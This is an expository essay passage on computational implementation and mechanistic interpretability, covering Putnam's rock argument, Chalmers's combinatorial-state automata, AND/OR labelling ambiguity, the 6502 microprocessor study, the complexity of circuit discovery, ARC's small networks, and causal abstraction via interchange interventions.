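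Putnam's mapping also covers only what actually happened. Suppose the traffic light has a fourth state, flashing amber, which always leads to red but doesn't occur during the run. No state of the rock is mapped to flashing amber, so nothing in the rock corresponds to the transition from flashing amber to red. Putnam matched the rock to a trace, the record of a single run, but an automaton includes all the runs that could have happened. A film of a chess game has the same limitation. It shows a king moving out of danger, but the king would make the same move if someone erased the attacking queen from the earlier frames.

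Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argued that the trace is enough for an argument about consciousness. His reason, quoted in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, is that deleting a part of a robot's program that never runs should not change what the robot experiences. Even if this argument is right about experience, it does not make the rock an example of computation. Someone who asks whether a network keeps track of threats wants to know what the network would do if the threat were absent.

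Requiring an implementation to satisfy counterfactuals excludes the rock as Putnam described it, but Chalmers found that an object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set meets the requirement. The clock takes the object through a sequence of states, and each new dial position gives another sequence, which can be mapped to any automaton states that the first one missed. Such an object implements every automaton without inputs, which Chalmers took as a sign that these automata have too little structure to describe anything interesting.

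Automata with inputs are only a little harder to imitate. If machine A records every digit it reads on a paper tape, we can sort the possible tapes into four groups by counting their 1s modulo 4. Whatever digit comes next, the updated tape falls in the correct group and the lamp shows the correct answer. Machine A therefore satisfies the definition for B's automaton, although nothing in the machine ever reads the tape. Chalmers's own example was a machine that always outputs zero. With an input record and a dial, it implements a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the answer. He called this result counterintuitive.

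His solution was the combinatorial-state automaton, whose total state is a list of substates. Each substate has a rule that determines its next value from the current list and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a separate region for each substate and the regions follow the rules for every combination of substate values, including combinations that never arise in normal use.

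For example, B's count fits into two binary digits. The ones digit changes whenever a 1 arrives, and the twos digit changes when a 1 arrives while the ones digit is already 1. We can read machine A's switch as the ones digit and its tape as the twos digit, which is 1 if the number of 1s on the tape is 2 or 3 modulo 4. This reading works on every normal run but fails if we change the switch directly, so an observer who only recorded the switch and the tape during normal runs would never find the mismatch. Suppose we turn the switch to "odd" when the tape has two 1s on it. Both digits are now 1, so the next 1 should change both to 0. The switch does move to "even", but the tape now has three 1s, so the twos digit is still 1. No other reading of the tape would help, because what the machine writes on it doesn't depend on the switch.

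A system could still satisfy the definition trivially if each of its parts stored the previous contents of all the parts. With three parts, it would triple in size at every step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers thought that a good definition should exclude even this imaginary system, but he did not know how to write one. His account depends on requiring separate regions, because without that requirement the parts add no constraint. Researchers have since proved a related result about neural networks. Under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

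### One circuit, two computations

Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock and the wall, but they do not always pick out a single computation. Dewhurst's *Rejecting the Received View* discusses a simple example that the philosopher Mark Sprevak gave in 2010. A circuit has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is 5 volts only if both inputs are.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Inputs → output if 5 V is 1 | Inputs → output if 0 V is 1 |
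| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fourth is the truth table for OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both labellings are reliable, cover every possible input, and use the same physical parts, so the circuit satisfies Chalmers's conditions for both AND and OR.

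Building the circuit into a larger one does not resolve the ambiguity. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 everywhere, every AND becomes an OR and every OR becomes an AND, while every NOT stays a NOT. The essay on Reducing Suffering gives an arithmetical example. A machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010 seems to be adding 1 and 1 to make 2. With the labels swapped, it turns 14 and 14 into 13. If the machine is an ordinary four-bit adder, it also follows a rule under the swapped labels: it adds the two numbers, adds one more, and keeps the last four binary digits. Here 14 + 14 + 1 is 29, or 11101 in binary, and the last four digits, 1101, are 13.

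Swapping all the labels loses no information, since anyone can translate one description into the other. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* presents a harder case, a gate that distinguishes low voltages (below 2.5 volts), middle voltages (2.5 to 5) and high voltages (above 5). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND if only high counts as 1, and OR if middle does too. Neither description can be translated into the other, because the AND description ignores the difference between low and middle, while the OR description ignores the difference between middle and high.

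Shagrir adds a second type of gate, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. This gate computes AND under both groupings, but they can still assign it different states at the same moment. With 3 volts on each input, it computes 0 AND 0 under one grouping and 1 AND 1 under the other. A row that alternates the two types of gate performs four ANDs under the first grouping, and AND, OR, AND, OR under the second. Shagrir argues that someone could build a very large computer this way, and that it would run two different programs of the same size on the same parts.

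### What could fix the labels

Sprevak argues that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) defends a version of this view in which a computing system must represent things in some domain and preserve certain relations between them. On this account, stomachs and hurricanes do not compute because they do not represent anything.

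However, content does not always determine whether a circuit computes AND or OR. Suppose the two inputs of Sprevak's circuit come from window sensors, and 5 volts means that a window is closed. The output then shows whether both windows are closed or at least one is open. We can describe the circuit as computing AND on whether each window is closed, or OR on whether each window is open.

The surroundings may help more to settle what a three-range gate computes. If the output drives a motor that starts only above 5 volts, the difference between middle and high voltages affects the motor, but the difference between low and middle does not. Piccinini has proposed that a computation depends on a system's functional task, and therefore on how its inputs and outputs interact with things such as keyboards and muscles. Shagrir replies that the surroundings can be ambiguous too. A motor might turn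 slowly at middle voltages and fast at high ones, and "movement" could then mean fast movement or any movement. Specifying the output physically would avoid this, but then a robot with a metal arm could never perform the same computation as a person with a flesh arm.

Dewhurst prefers to identify computations by mechanism alone, even if this draws fewer distinctions between them. He builds on Piccinini's account of computation as the processing of digits, where two states are the same digit if the mechanism treats them the same way. The circuit has two kinds of digit and a fixed way of processing them, and is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate until someone labels it. Similarly, a vending machine may accept American quarters and Panamanian coins of the same size and weight. Its internal state registers a coin of that kind, and the country where the machine stands determines which currency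 we take the state to represent. Dewhurst accepts that a chess computer and a stock-market predictor with identical internal mechanisms would perform the same computation, although Sprevak warned him that computer scientists would disagree.

Shagrir describes a related answer that Scheutz offered in 2001. An investigator first adopts a physical theory, such as circuit theory, that already groups physical states into types. The system has one "characteristic automaton", which includes every causal distinction between those types. The characteristic automaton of Shagrir's first gate is a three-valued gate, and both AND and OR follow from it. Shagrir considers Scheutz's account an improvement on Chalmers's, but the gate still implements both AND and OR.

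Chalmers accepts that one computer can run several programs, and holds that whether it is running any particular one is still an objective question. This is a good answer to Searle, because several descriptions of the same system can all be objectively true. But it doesn't settle which of those descriptions an investigator should report.

For someone studying a network, choosing between AND and OR matters less than grouping the physical states correctly. If a unit in a chess network is active when the king is safe and inactive when it is threatened, we can call it a safety unit or a threat unit and make the same predictions. But an investigator who describes a three-valued gate as AND will miss differences between low and middle voltages that may affect something later in the system.

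In a learned system, another part of the system may do some of this grouping. Kirby's *Putnamizing the Liquid State* (2009) discusses reservoir computing, where inputs disturb a complicated system and a simple trained layer reads the result. Fernando and Sojakka (2003) used a tank of water as the complicated system, with the inputs making waves on its surface. The trained layer has to group the waves in a way that produces correct answers, whereas a philosopher can read any computation into them. Kirby notes that training the layer twice may produce two different groupings, so some arbitrariness remains. The later layers of an ordinary neural network likewise limit how an investigator can sensibly group the activations of the earlier ones.

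### When a program implements the machine

The circuits above implement their automata directly. In a chess computer, one machine implements another by running a program, and simple mappings from physical states to abstract ones often fail. Joslin drew attention to this problem in 2006, and virtual memory is the standard example. An operating system gives each program a set of numbered addresses and keeps a table showing where their contents are stored. When memory runs short, it moves some contents to a disk and may later bring them back to a different place, updating the table each time.

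Suppose a chess program stores a 1 at address 40 whenever the king is under threat. At noon, address 40 might correspond to the 7,000th cell of a memory chip. A minute later its contents might be on the disk, and a minute after that in the 52,000th cell, while the 7,000th holds part of a photograph. An observer who learned at noon that a charge in the 7,000th cell means a threat could then misread the photograph's data as a threat to the king. The program also breaks Chalmers's rule that each part must have its own region, although the computer is running it correctly.

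Chalmers had anticipated this and suggested two remedies. One is to relax the rule, but he did not know how far he could relax it without readmitting false implementations. The other is to work in two stages, where the hardware implements a complicated automaton that includes the memory and the table, and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the chess program. To find out whether the king is under threat, we look up the current location of address 40 in the table and then read what is stored there.

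Joslin argued that the complexity of such mappings is a serious problem for any theory that defines implementation by a mapping. A theory that allows complicated mappings may again count the rock as performing the computation, while one that allows only simple mappings may exclude ordinary software. Tyler Millhouse, in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, replies that Joslin overstates the complexity and that his cases may even favour requiring simple mappings. The virtual-memory example gives this reply some support, because the instruction to consult the table stays the same length however often the contents move, whereas the rock's mapping needs a new entry for every minute.

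Joslin also imagined a harmless computer worm that calculates the digits of π. It runs for a few steps on one computer, then moves to another, taking its results with it. Millhouse sees nothing unusual in what happens on each computer. He is puzzled by what makes these separate episodes a single computation, and he knew of no work on that question in the literature on implementation. An investigator with complete access to one of the computers would find only part of the computation.

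Kirby credits Joslin with reversing Putnam's procedure, which started with an automaton and looked for a way to impose it on a rock. Joslin started with a physical system and asked what kind of computing it does well. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) formalizes this as the problem of finding an algorithm that takes a physical system and identifies the automaton it "naturally implements". Detecting a virtual machine in a trained network is a similar problem, though the network may keep the same information in different places at different times, and it does not come with a table that the investigator knows how to read.

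### Do the virtual machine's laws follow from the physics?

A bridging law connects the terms of one level of description to those of another. For example, it might specify which physical states of a computer amount to a threatened king in chess. Sloman and Chrisley deny that the laws of a virtual machine follow logically from a physical description of the computer, however complete. The description contains no terms for kings or threats, so no law about them can be deduced from it alone. Scheutz argues that the virtual machine's structure can still be derived by abstraction. We start with the causal relations between the physical states, keep the pattern of which state leads to which, and ignore what the states are made of.

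Applying this procedure to machine B gives us the structure of its automaton but not what the states represent. Suppose B has four stable voltage patterns. An input of 1 moves it from each pattern to the next, and from the last back to the first, while an input of 0 leaves the pattern unchanged. If we discard the voltages, we are left with four states in a ring, which is B's automaton. We have derived it without using the concept of counting, but the same ring also describes a device that tracks whose turn it is in a four-player game, where a 1 means that someone has finished a turn.

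The two positions are therefore more compatible than they appear. Scheutz is right that the pattern of transitions can follow from the physical facts, and Sloman and Chrisley are right that the concept of a threat does not follow from that pattern alone. Scheutz's later framework, which relates machines with different ontologies without reducing one to the other, seems to allow for this. *The Existence of Software* criticises a different claim of Sloman's, that software objects are not physical. It argues that they have locations, consist of electricity in an electronic computer, and are patterns in the interactions of lower-level machines. Someone could accept all this and still deny that physics has a term for every such pattern.

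Abstraction also requires someone to decide first which physical differences count. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* treats this as the problem of singling out one computation. It compares the problem to how physicists group states in statistical mechanics and argues that such grouping is not always based on physics alone. Engineers can use circuit theory and the designer's specification to justify treating 4.8 volts and 5.1 volts as the same signal. The activations of a trained network have no comparable specification. An investigator has to find out whether activations of 0.31 and 0.34 in a chess network have the same effect on its next move, or whether the difference separates a safe king from a threatened one.

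## Why is a program hard to read off a fully observed mechanism?

An investigator with full access to a chess network could change one activation from 0.31 to 0.34, check whether the network's next move changes, and repeat this for every other activation. This would produce an enormous table of measurements, but the investigator would still have to work out which program, if any, the network was running.

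Sloman and Chrisley argued that inferring a virtual machine from physical traces requires decompiling, which means recovering a readable high-level program from a low-level implementation. They warned that the search for such a program might outlast the universe, which is easy to believe if the search is blind. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ texts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. A 30-character keyboard can produce about 10⁸⁸ strings of 60 characters, and most programs are much longer than that.

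Programmers who decompile ordinary software start with a lot of knowledge. They know the processor's instruction set, so they can tell an addition from a jump to another part of the program, and they often recognise the pattern a compiler produces for a loop. Someone who has only voltage measurements must first find out which voltages count as 1s, and which 1s and 0s are instructions.

Sloman and Chrisley's warning could mean several things:

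- **Impossible in principle.** No method could recover the program, even with unlimited time.
- **Intractable in the worst case.** Some method would always succeed eventually, but for some systems every method would take impractically long.
- **Hard with present tools.** Nobody yet knows how to do it for most systems, but better methods might make it routine.

The remark about the universe is best read as a claim that the search is intractable, because a search that would eventually succeed is possible in principle. Researchers have recovered readable programs from some small transformers, which is compatible with that claim, because a problem that is intractable in the worst case can still have many easy cases.

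### A processor with nothing hidden

The best-known demonstration that complete data may not be enough comes from neuroscience. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016; journal version 2017) applied standard methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the silicon of a nearly identical chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

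Students of computer engineering learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch other parts on or off. Registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The researchers wanted to know whether their methods would produce anything like this description.

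"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others, so an observer might wrongly conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". In fact, the transistors perform simple functions such as addition. If only one game needs a certain kind of subtraction when it starts, removing a transistor used for it will stop only that game.

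Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what makes it fire most, such as a line at a particular angle. Jonas and Kording then looked for similar tuning in the transistors by comparing how often each one switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. These transistors probably switched on more often at certain stages of a game, when the screen was also brighter or darker.

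Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs had little or no correlation, yet a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how larger groups behaved. This showed that the transistors were coordinated, but not what the coordination was for.

For the connectivity analysis, an algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their positions and connections. It found several types, although the chip has only one kind of transistor. The groupings reflected both local and chip-wide wiring and did not correspond neatly to parts such as registers and adders.

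Dimensionality reduction summarises the activity of many parts as a few patterns that together account for most of it. Some matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but most mixed several signals. The researchers could recognise the clock because they already had a list of the chip's signals. They could also learn little about what the processor does on each tick from knowing that it has a clock.

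These failures occur partly because the processor reuses its parts. A register might hold the player's score at one moment and the position of a barrel shortly afterwards, and the same adder might work on both. Methods that average a transistor's activity over a whole game mix these uses.

Critics can fairly object that three games are too few. Jonas and Kording accepted that lesions might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. An experimenter with a real 6502 could write one program that only adds and another that only copies, and compare them. This is harder with an unfamiliar system, because the experimenter must already suspect that adding and copying are separate operations.

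The study also didn't test any hypotheses about mechanism. It searched for patterns in the data, whereas an engineer who suspected that a region was an adder could set its inputs to 3 and 5 and check whether the output was 8. The chip's history supports this objection, since people who knew what to look for could make sense of the same hardware. The team that reconstructed the chip combined algorithms with human judgement to label regions and identify circuits.

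The third objection is that a method could fail on a chip and still work on a brain. Brains are noisy and redundant, and their areas may be more specialised than the regions of a processor. Jonas and Kording replied that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor rather than hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves identically every time, and an experimenter can alter any part of it. This is a good reply for lesions, which are harder to interpret in a redundant system. It is weaker for tuning, where specialisation might help, although they suspected that the apparent specialisation of brain areas is partly an illusion.

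A trained network is as accessible as the chip, but nobody has a designer's diagram to check the results against. The study also gave its methods an easier task than the one Sloman and Chrisley had in mind. All three games run on the same processor, and the program in memory determines which one is Donkey Kong. A complete account of the registers and adders would describe the machine that runs the game but would not identify the barrels and ladders.

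### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

It would take a mathematical proof, not just failed methods, to show that decompiling is impossible. The obvious candidate is Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem about properties of the function a program computes, such as whether the program ever outputs "odd". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

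Rice's theorem depends on programs that can use unlimited memory and run forever. A fixed neural network performs a fixed number of steps, and on a real computer its inputs can take only finitely many values, so an investigator could in principle answer any question about the function it computes by trying every input. Even with real-valued inputs, a ReLU network's function has finitely many linear pieces, which the investigator could check one at a time. The theorem can become relevant again if a network reads and writes an unlimited external memory.

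Although the theorem's assumptions fail, trying every input is still rarely practical. A network with 100 binary inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible input combinations. At a billion per second, testing them all would take nearly 3,000 times the current age of the universe.

Rice's theorem also concerns properties of the function a program computes, whereas the question of which algorithm a network uses is about its steps, which can be inspected. The two sealed machines with lamps compute the same function, so no property of that function can tell them apart.

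### The cost of finding a circuit

Complexity theory is the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For problems in the class NP, an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. NP-complete problems are both NP-hard and in NP.

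*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies this theory to multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer feeds the next. It defines a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient for a given input if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed.

Suppose an investigator wants a sufficient circuit of ten neurons in a network of 400. Checking a candidate on one input is easy, since it only requires running the circuit. But there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten neurons from 400, and checking a billion of them per second would take over 800 years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, even checking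 a candidate is hard, and the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP.

The table gives their results for several questions.

| What the investigator wants | For particular inputs | For every possible input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small circuit that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
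| A few neurons whose activations, copied from one input, give that input's output on other inputs | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it cannot lose | Tractable | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Tractable | Unknown |

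The four hard questions remain hard even when the network is shallow. They also remain hard when an approximate answer is acceptable, at least under the five definitions of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues studied. They also proved that a related problem, finding the smallest set of input features that determines a network's decision, is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) had earlier studied questions of this kind.

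The tractable questions are less demanding. To find neurons that respond to threatened kings, an investigator can run the network on positions with and without threats and compare the activations. To find a sufficient circuit that fails without one particular neuron, the investigator can list the neurons and imagine removing them in order. The whole network gives the right output, and a network with no neurons left presumably does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. A binary search over the list finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. However, the resulting circuit may contain thousands of neurons that contribute nothing.

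It is also practical to check whether an output stays the same when any combination of neurons is removed from a small chosen group. A group of ten neurons has only 1,024 combinations.

These results help explain why existing tools have a mixed record. One popular method removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that barely affects the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits reliably. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the method is well suited to finding circuits with at least one indispensable neuron. Such a circuit can match the network on the investigator's examples but fail on others, and small changes to the method's settings can produce a quite different circuit.

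All of this concerns the worst case. Trained networks might have some regular structure that makes their circuits easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Investigators can also translate NP-complete problems into logic problems, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. But a small circuit is still only a set of neurons, and working out its algorithm takes further effort. Complete access to a mechanism also doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it, because programmers can deliberately obfuscate a program, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand.

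### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, part of the theory behind such results, was refuted in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the hypothesis stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI refuted it by giving a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation.

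The NP-hardness results in the table still stand, because the new algorithms do not run in polynomial time. The results about shallow networks show that the problems are W[1]-hard. This means roughly that if their difficulty could be confined to a small quantity, such as depth, the same would be true of a whole class of problems for which this is thought to be impossible. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that it is impossible. That may still be true, but an important argument for it is gone. The many specific lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis have also lost that support.

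The refutation changes nothing yet for anyone trying to analyse a real network. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does not beat exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

Researchers disagree about how far present tools fall short. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in networks with up to trillions of weights. Researchers had made sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez,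 Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what networks can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as networks grow.

If Cammarata is right, decompiling should become easier, but it would still take work. Engineers know exactly how each transistor in the 6502 responds to a voltage, but they cannot work out from this alone what game is running.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied networks small enough that complete understanding seems achievable. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. In the task ARC has studied longest, a network receives a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second-largest.

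ARC requires an explanation of a network to let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without testing it on examples. The facts the explanation relies on must also contain no more unexplained coincidence, measured in bits, than training could have put there. An explanation could meet this standard without being readable, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows that it might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. So meeting this standard is different from finding a virtual machine, though the smallest networks turned out to have mechanisms that people can follow.

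The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that is always right. Its two hidden neurons effectively compute the second number minus the first and the first minus the second, setting negative results to zero. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the final activations are 2 and 0. The output layer turns these into a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly chooses the first.

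The trained network does nearly the same thing. Its output is made of six flat pieces, and ARC checked each one. On two of them, the network gives the two numbers almost equal weight, to within about one part in 2,048. That discrepancy implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation uses about 40 bits of coincidence, including 22 from the near-equalities. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

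The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every piece separately would no longer count as an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar pieces together. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure.

ARC has not managed to explain the third network, which has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons. The network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC did work out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest, or zero if all of those are negative. Another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the largest so far, and two of them leave out one earlier number when finding the largest. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the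 largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade network's. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the errors from approximating them add up. Volunteers working on the problem found that the activations of four neurons closely follow a simple formula involving the largest and second-largest numbers so far. They found much of this by watching the network run, whereas ARC's standard requires deriving it from the weights.

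ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random examples. ARC has since done better than random testing for some much larger networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. According to its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for an equally accurate estimate. But those networks were untrained, and the method relies on their weights being random. ARC has not yet extended it to trained networks.

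## How is a proposed algorithm tested against a network?

Testing a proposed algorithm is easier than starting from the weights, as ARC did. Suppose a network reads three whole numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. It might add a and b first and then c, or it might add b and c first and then a. Both methods give the same output, so the investigator has to look inside the network for a subtotal and find out how the network uses it.

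### What a probe can establish

An obvious first step is to train a probe to read a + b from a layer's activations, but even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network computes or uses the sum. The unit that holds a + b may have outgoing weights of zero, in which case nothing later in the network depends on it. Or the layer may hold a and b separately, and the probe may be adding them. Even a linear probe can do this, because it computes a weighted sum of the activations. The investigator can check for this by training the same probe on the raw inputs. If it does equally well there, its success on the layer is not evidence that the layer has computed anything.

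A probe's failure isn't decisive either, because the network may store the subtotal in a form that the probe cannot read.

According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many kinds of information in the activations of language networks, such as sentence length and grammatical categories. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, showed that a network may use little of this information. They trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences were tricky, such as "every baker eats no bread", and the judgement depends on how the matching phrases in the two sentences are related.

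A probe could read the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every place the researchers looked. They then replaced the activations at each place with those from another pair of sentences. If BERT used the relation stored there, its answer should have changed accordingly, but this happened at only a few places. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels, to account for what it could learn by itself, made little difference to the pattern.

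### What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction makes precise what it means for a network to use a subtotal as an algorithm says it does. The definition has four parts:

1. **A high-level model.** The investigator writes the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule that computes each one from earlier ones. For "add a and b first", the variables are the inputs a, b and c, the subtotal S = a + b, and the output S + c.
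2. **An alignment map.** This function, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the variables. It might read S from a certain group of units in the second layer. The inputs and the output need no search, since the network and the model share them.
3. **Matched interventions.** If τ translates some pattern of activations in that group as 9, then forcing the group into that pattern matches setting S to 9 in the model.
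4. **Commuting.** The investigator can intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate the result. Or the investigator can translate first and make the matching intervention on the model. Both routes must lead to the same values.

In symbols, the last condition is τ(Nᵢ(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)). Here Nᵢ(x) is the state of the network on input x under intervention i, and H_τ(i) is the high-level model under the matching intervention. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if this equation holds for every input and every matched intervention. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adds that every state of the model must correspond to at least one state of the network under τ.

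Like Chalmers's conditions for implementation, this definition also covers states that never arise in normal use.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Investigators rarely know in advance which pattern of activations represents a given value, such as 9. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the pattern from another run. The network processes two inputs, called the base and the source. The investigator copies the activations at one site from the source run into the base run, then lets the base run continue.

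Suppose the adding network's base input is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7). If the site holds a + b, the copied subtotal is 9, and the network adds the 3 from the base to get 12. If the site holds b + c, the copied subtotal is 12, and the network adds the 1 from the base to get 13.

The choice of source matters, and the table shows the patched output for three possible sources. Geiger and colleagues, who introduced this example, used (4, 5, 6), which gives 12 in both cases.

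| What the site holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the source (4, 5, 7), an output of 13 rules out a + b but leaves b + c and a + c possible. The source (4, 6, 8) gives a different output for each of the five possibilities. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines a recursive version of the procedure, in which the copied activations come from a run that already contains a swap.

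Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which the patched network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. The hypothesis that the site holds a + b scores 100% if it is correct, but it still scores 6.7% if the site holds b + c, because some outputs match the prediction by coincidence.

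Chance matches are far more common when the answer is only yes or no, so a wrong hypothesis may score about 50%. The high-level model also predicts that many swaps will leave the answer unchanged, and a site that has no effect on the network's output will pass all of those trials. Geiger and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs for which the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the answer.

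### When a variable is spread across units

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where", because the investigator first chooses an algorithm and then searches the network for its variables. The search can be long, since even a layer of 16 units has 65,535 groups of units to try, and the right site may not be a group of units at all.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that computes AND. Each of its two hidden units holds a mixture of both inputs, because the network treats the inputs as a point on a plane and rotates that point by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two activations and subtracts 1.8, and a positive result means "true".

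Suppose the investigator's high-level model has one variable for each input. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first variable from source to base should produce (1, 1), for which the answer is "true".

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
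| Base, with the first unit copied from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base, with the first rotated coordinate copied | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Copying either the first or the second unit gives the wrong answer. For the last row, the investigator undoes the 20-degree rotation in both runs, which makes the first coordinate equal to the first input. The investigator then copies that coordinate, reapplies the rotation, and lets the network finish.

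In a constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of units, and no two groups overlap. A distributed abstraction first applies a reversible function to each layer's activations, producing as many new coordinates as there were units, and then gives each variable its own group of coordinates. Researchers usually restrict the function to rotations, because an unrestricted one can match almost any network to any algorithm.

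Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation automatically:

1. The investigator picks a layer, decides how many coordinates each variable gets, and starts with an arbitrary rotation.
2. The network processes a base and a source, and the investigator rotates both sets of activations.
3. The investigator replaces one variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, rotates back, and lets the network finish.
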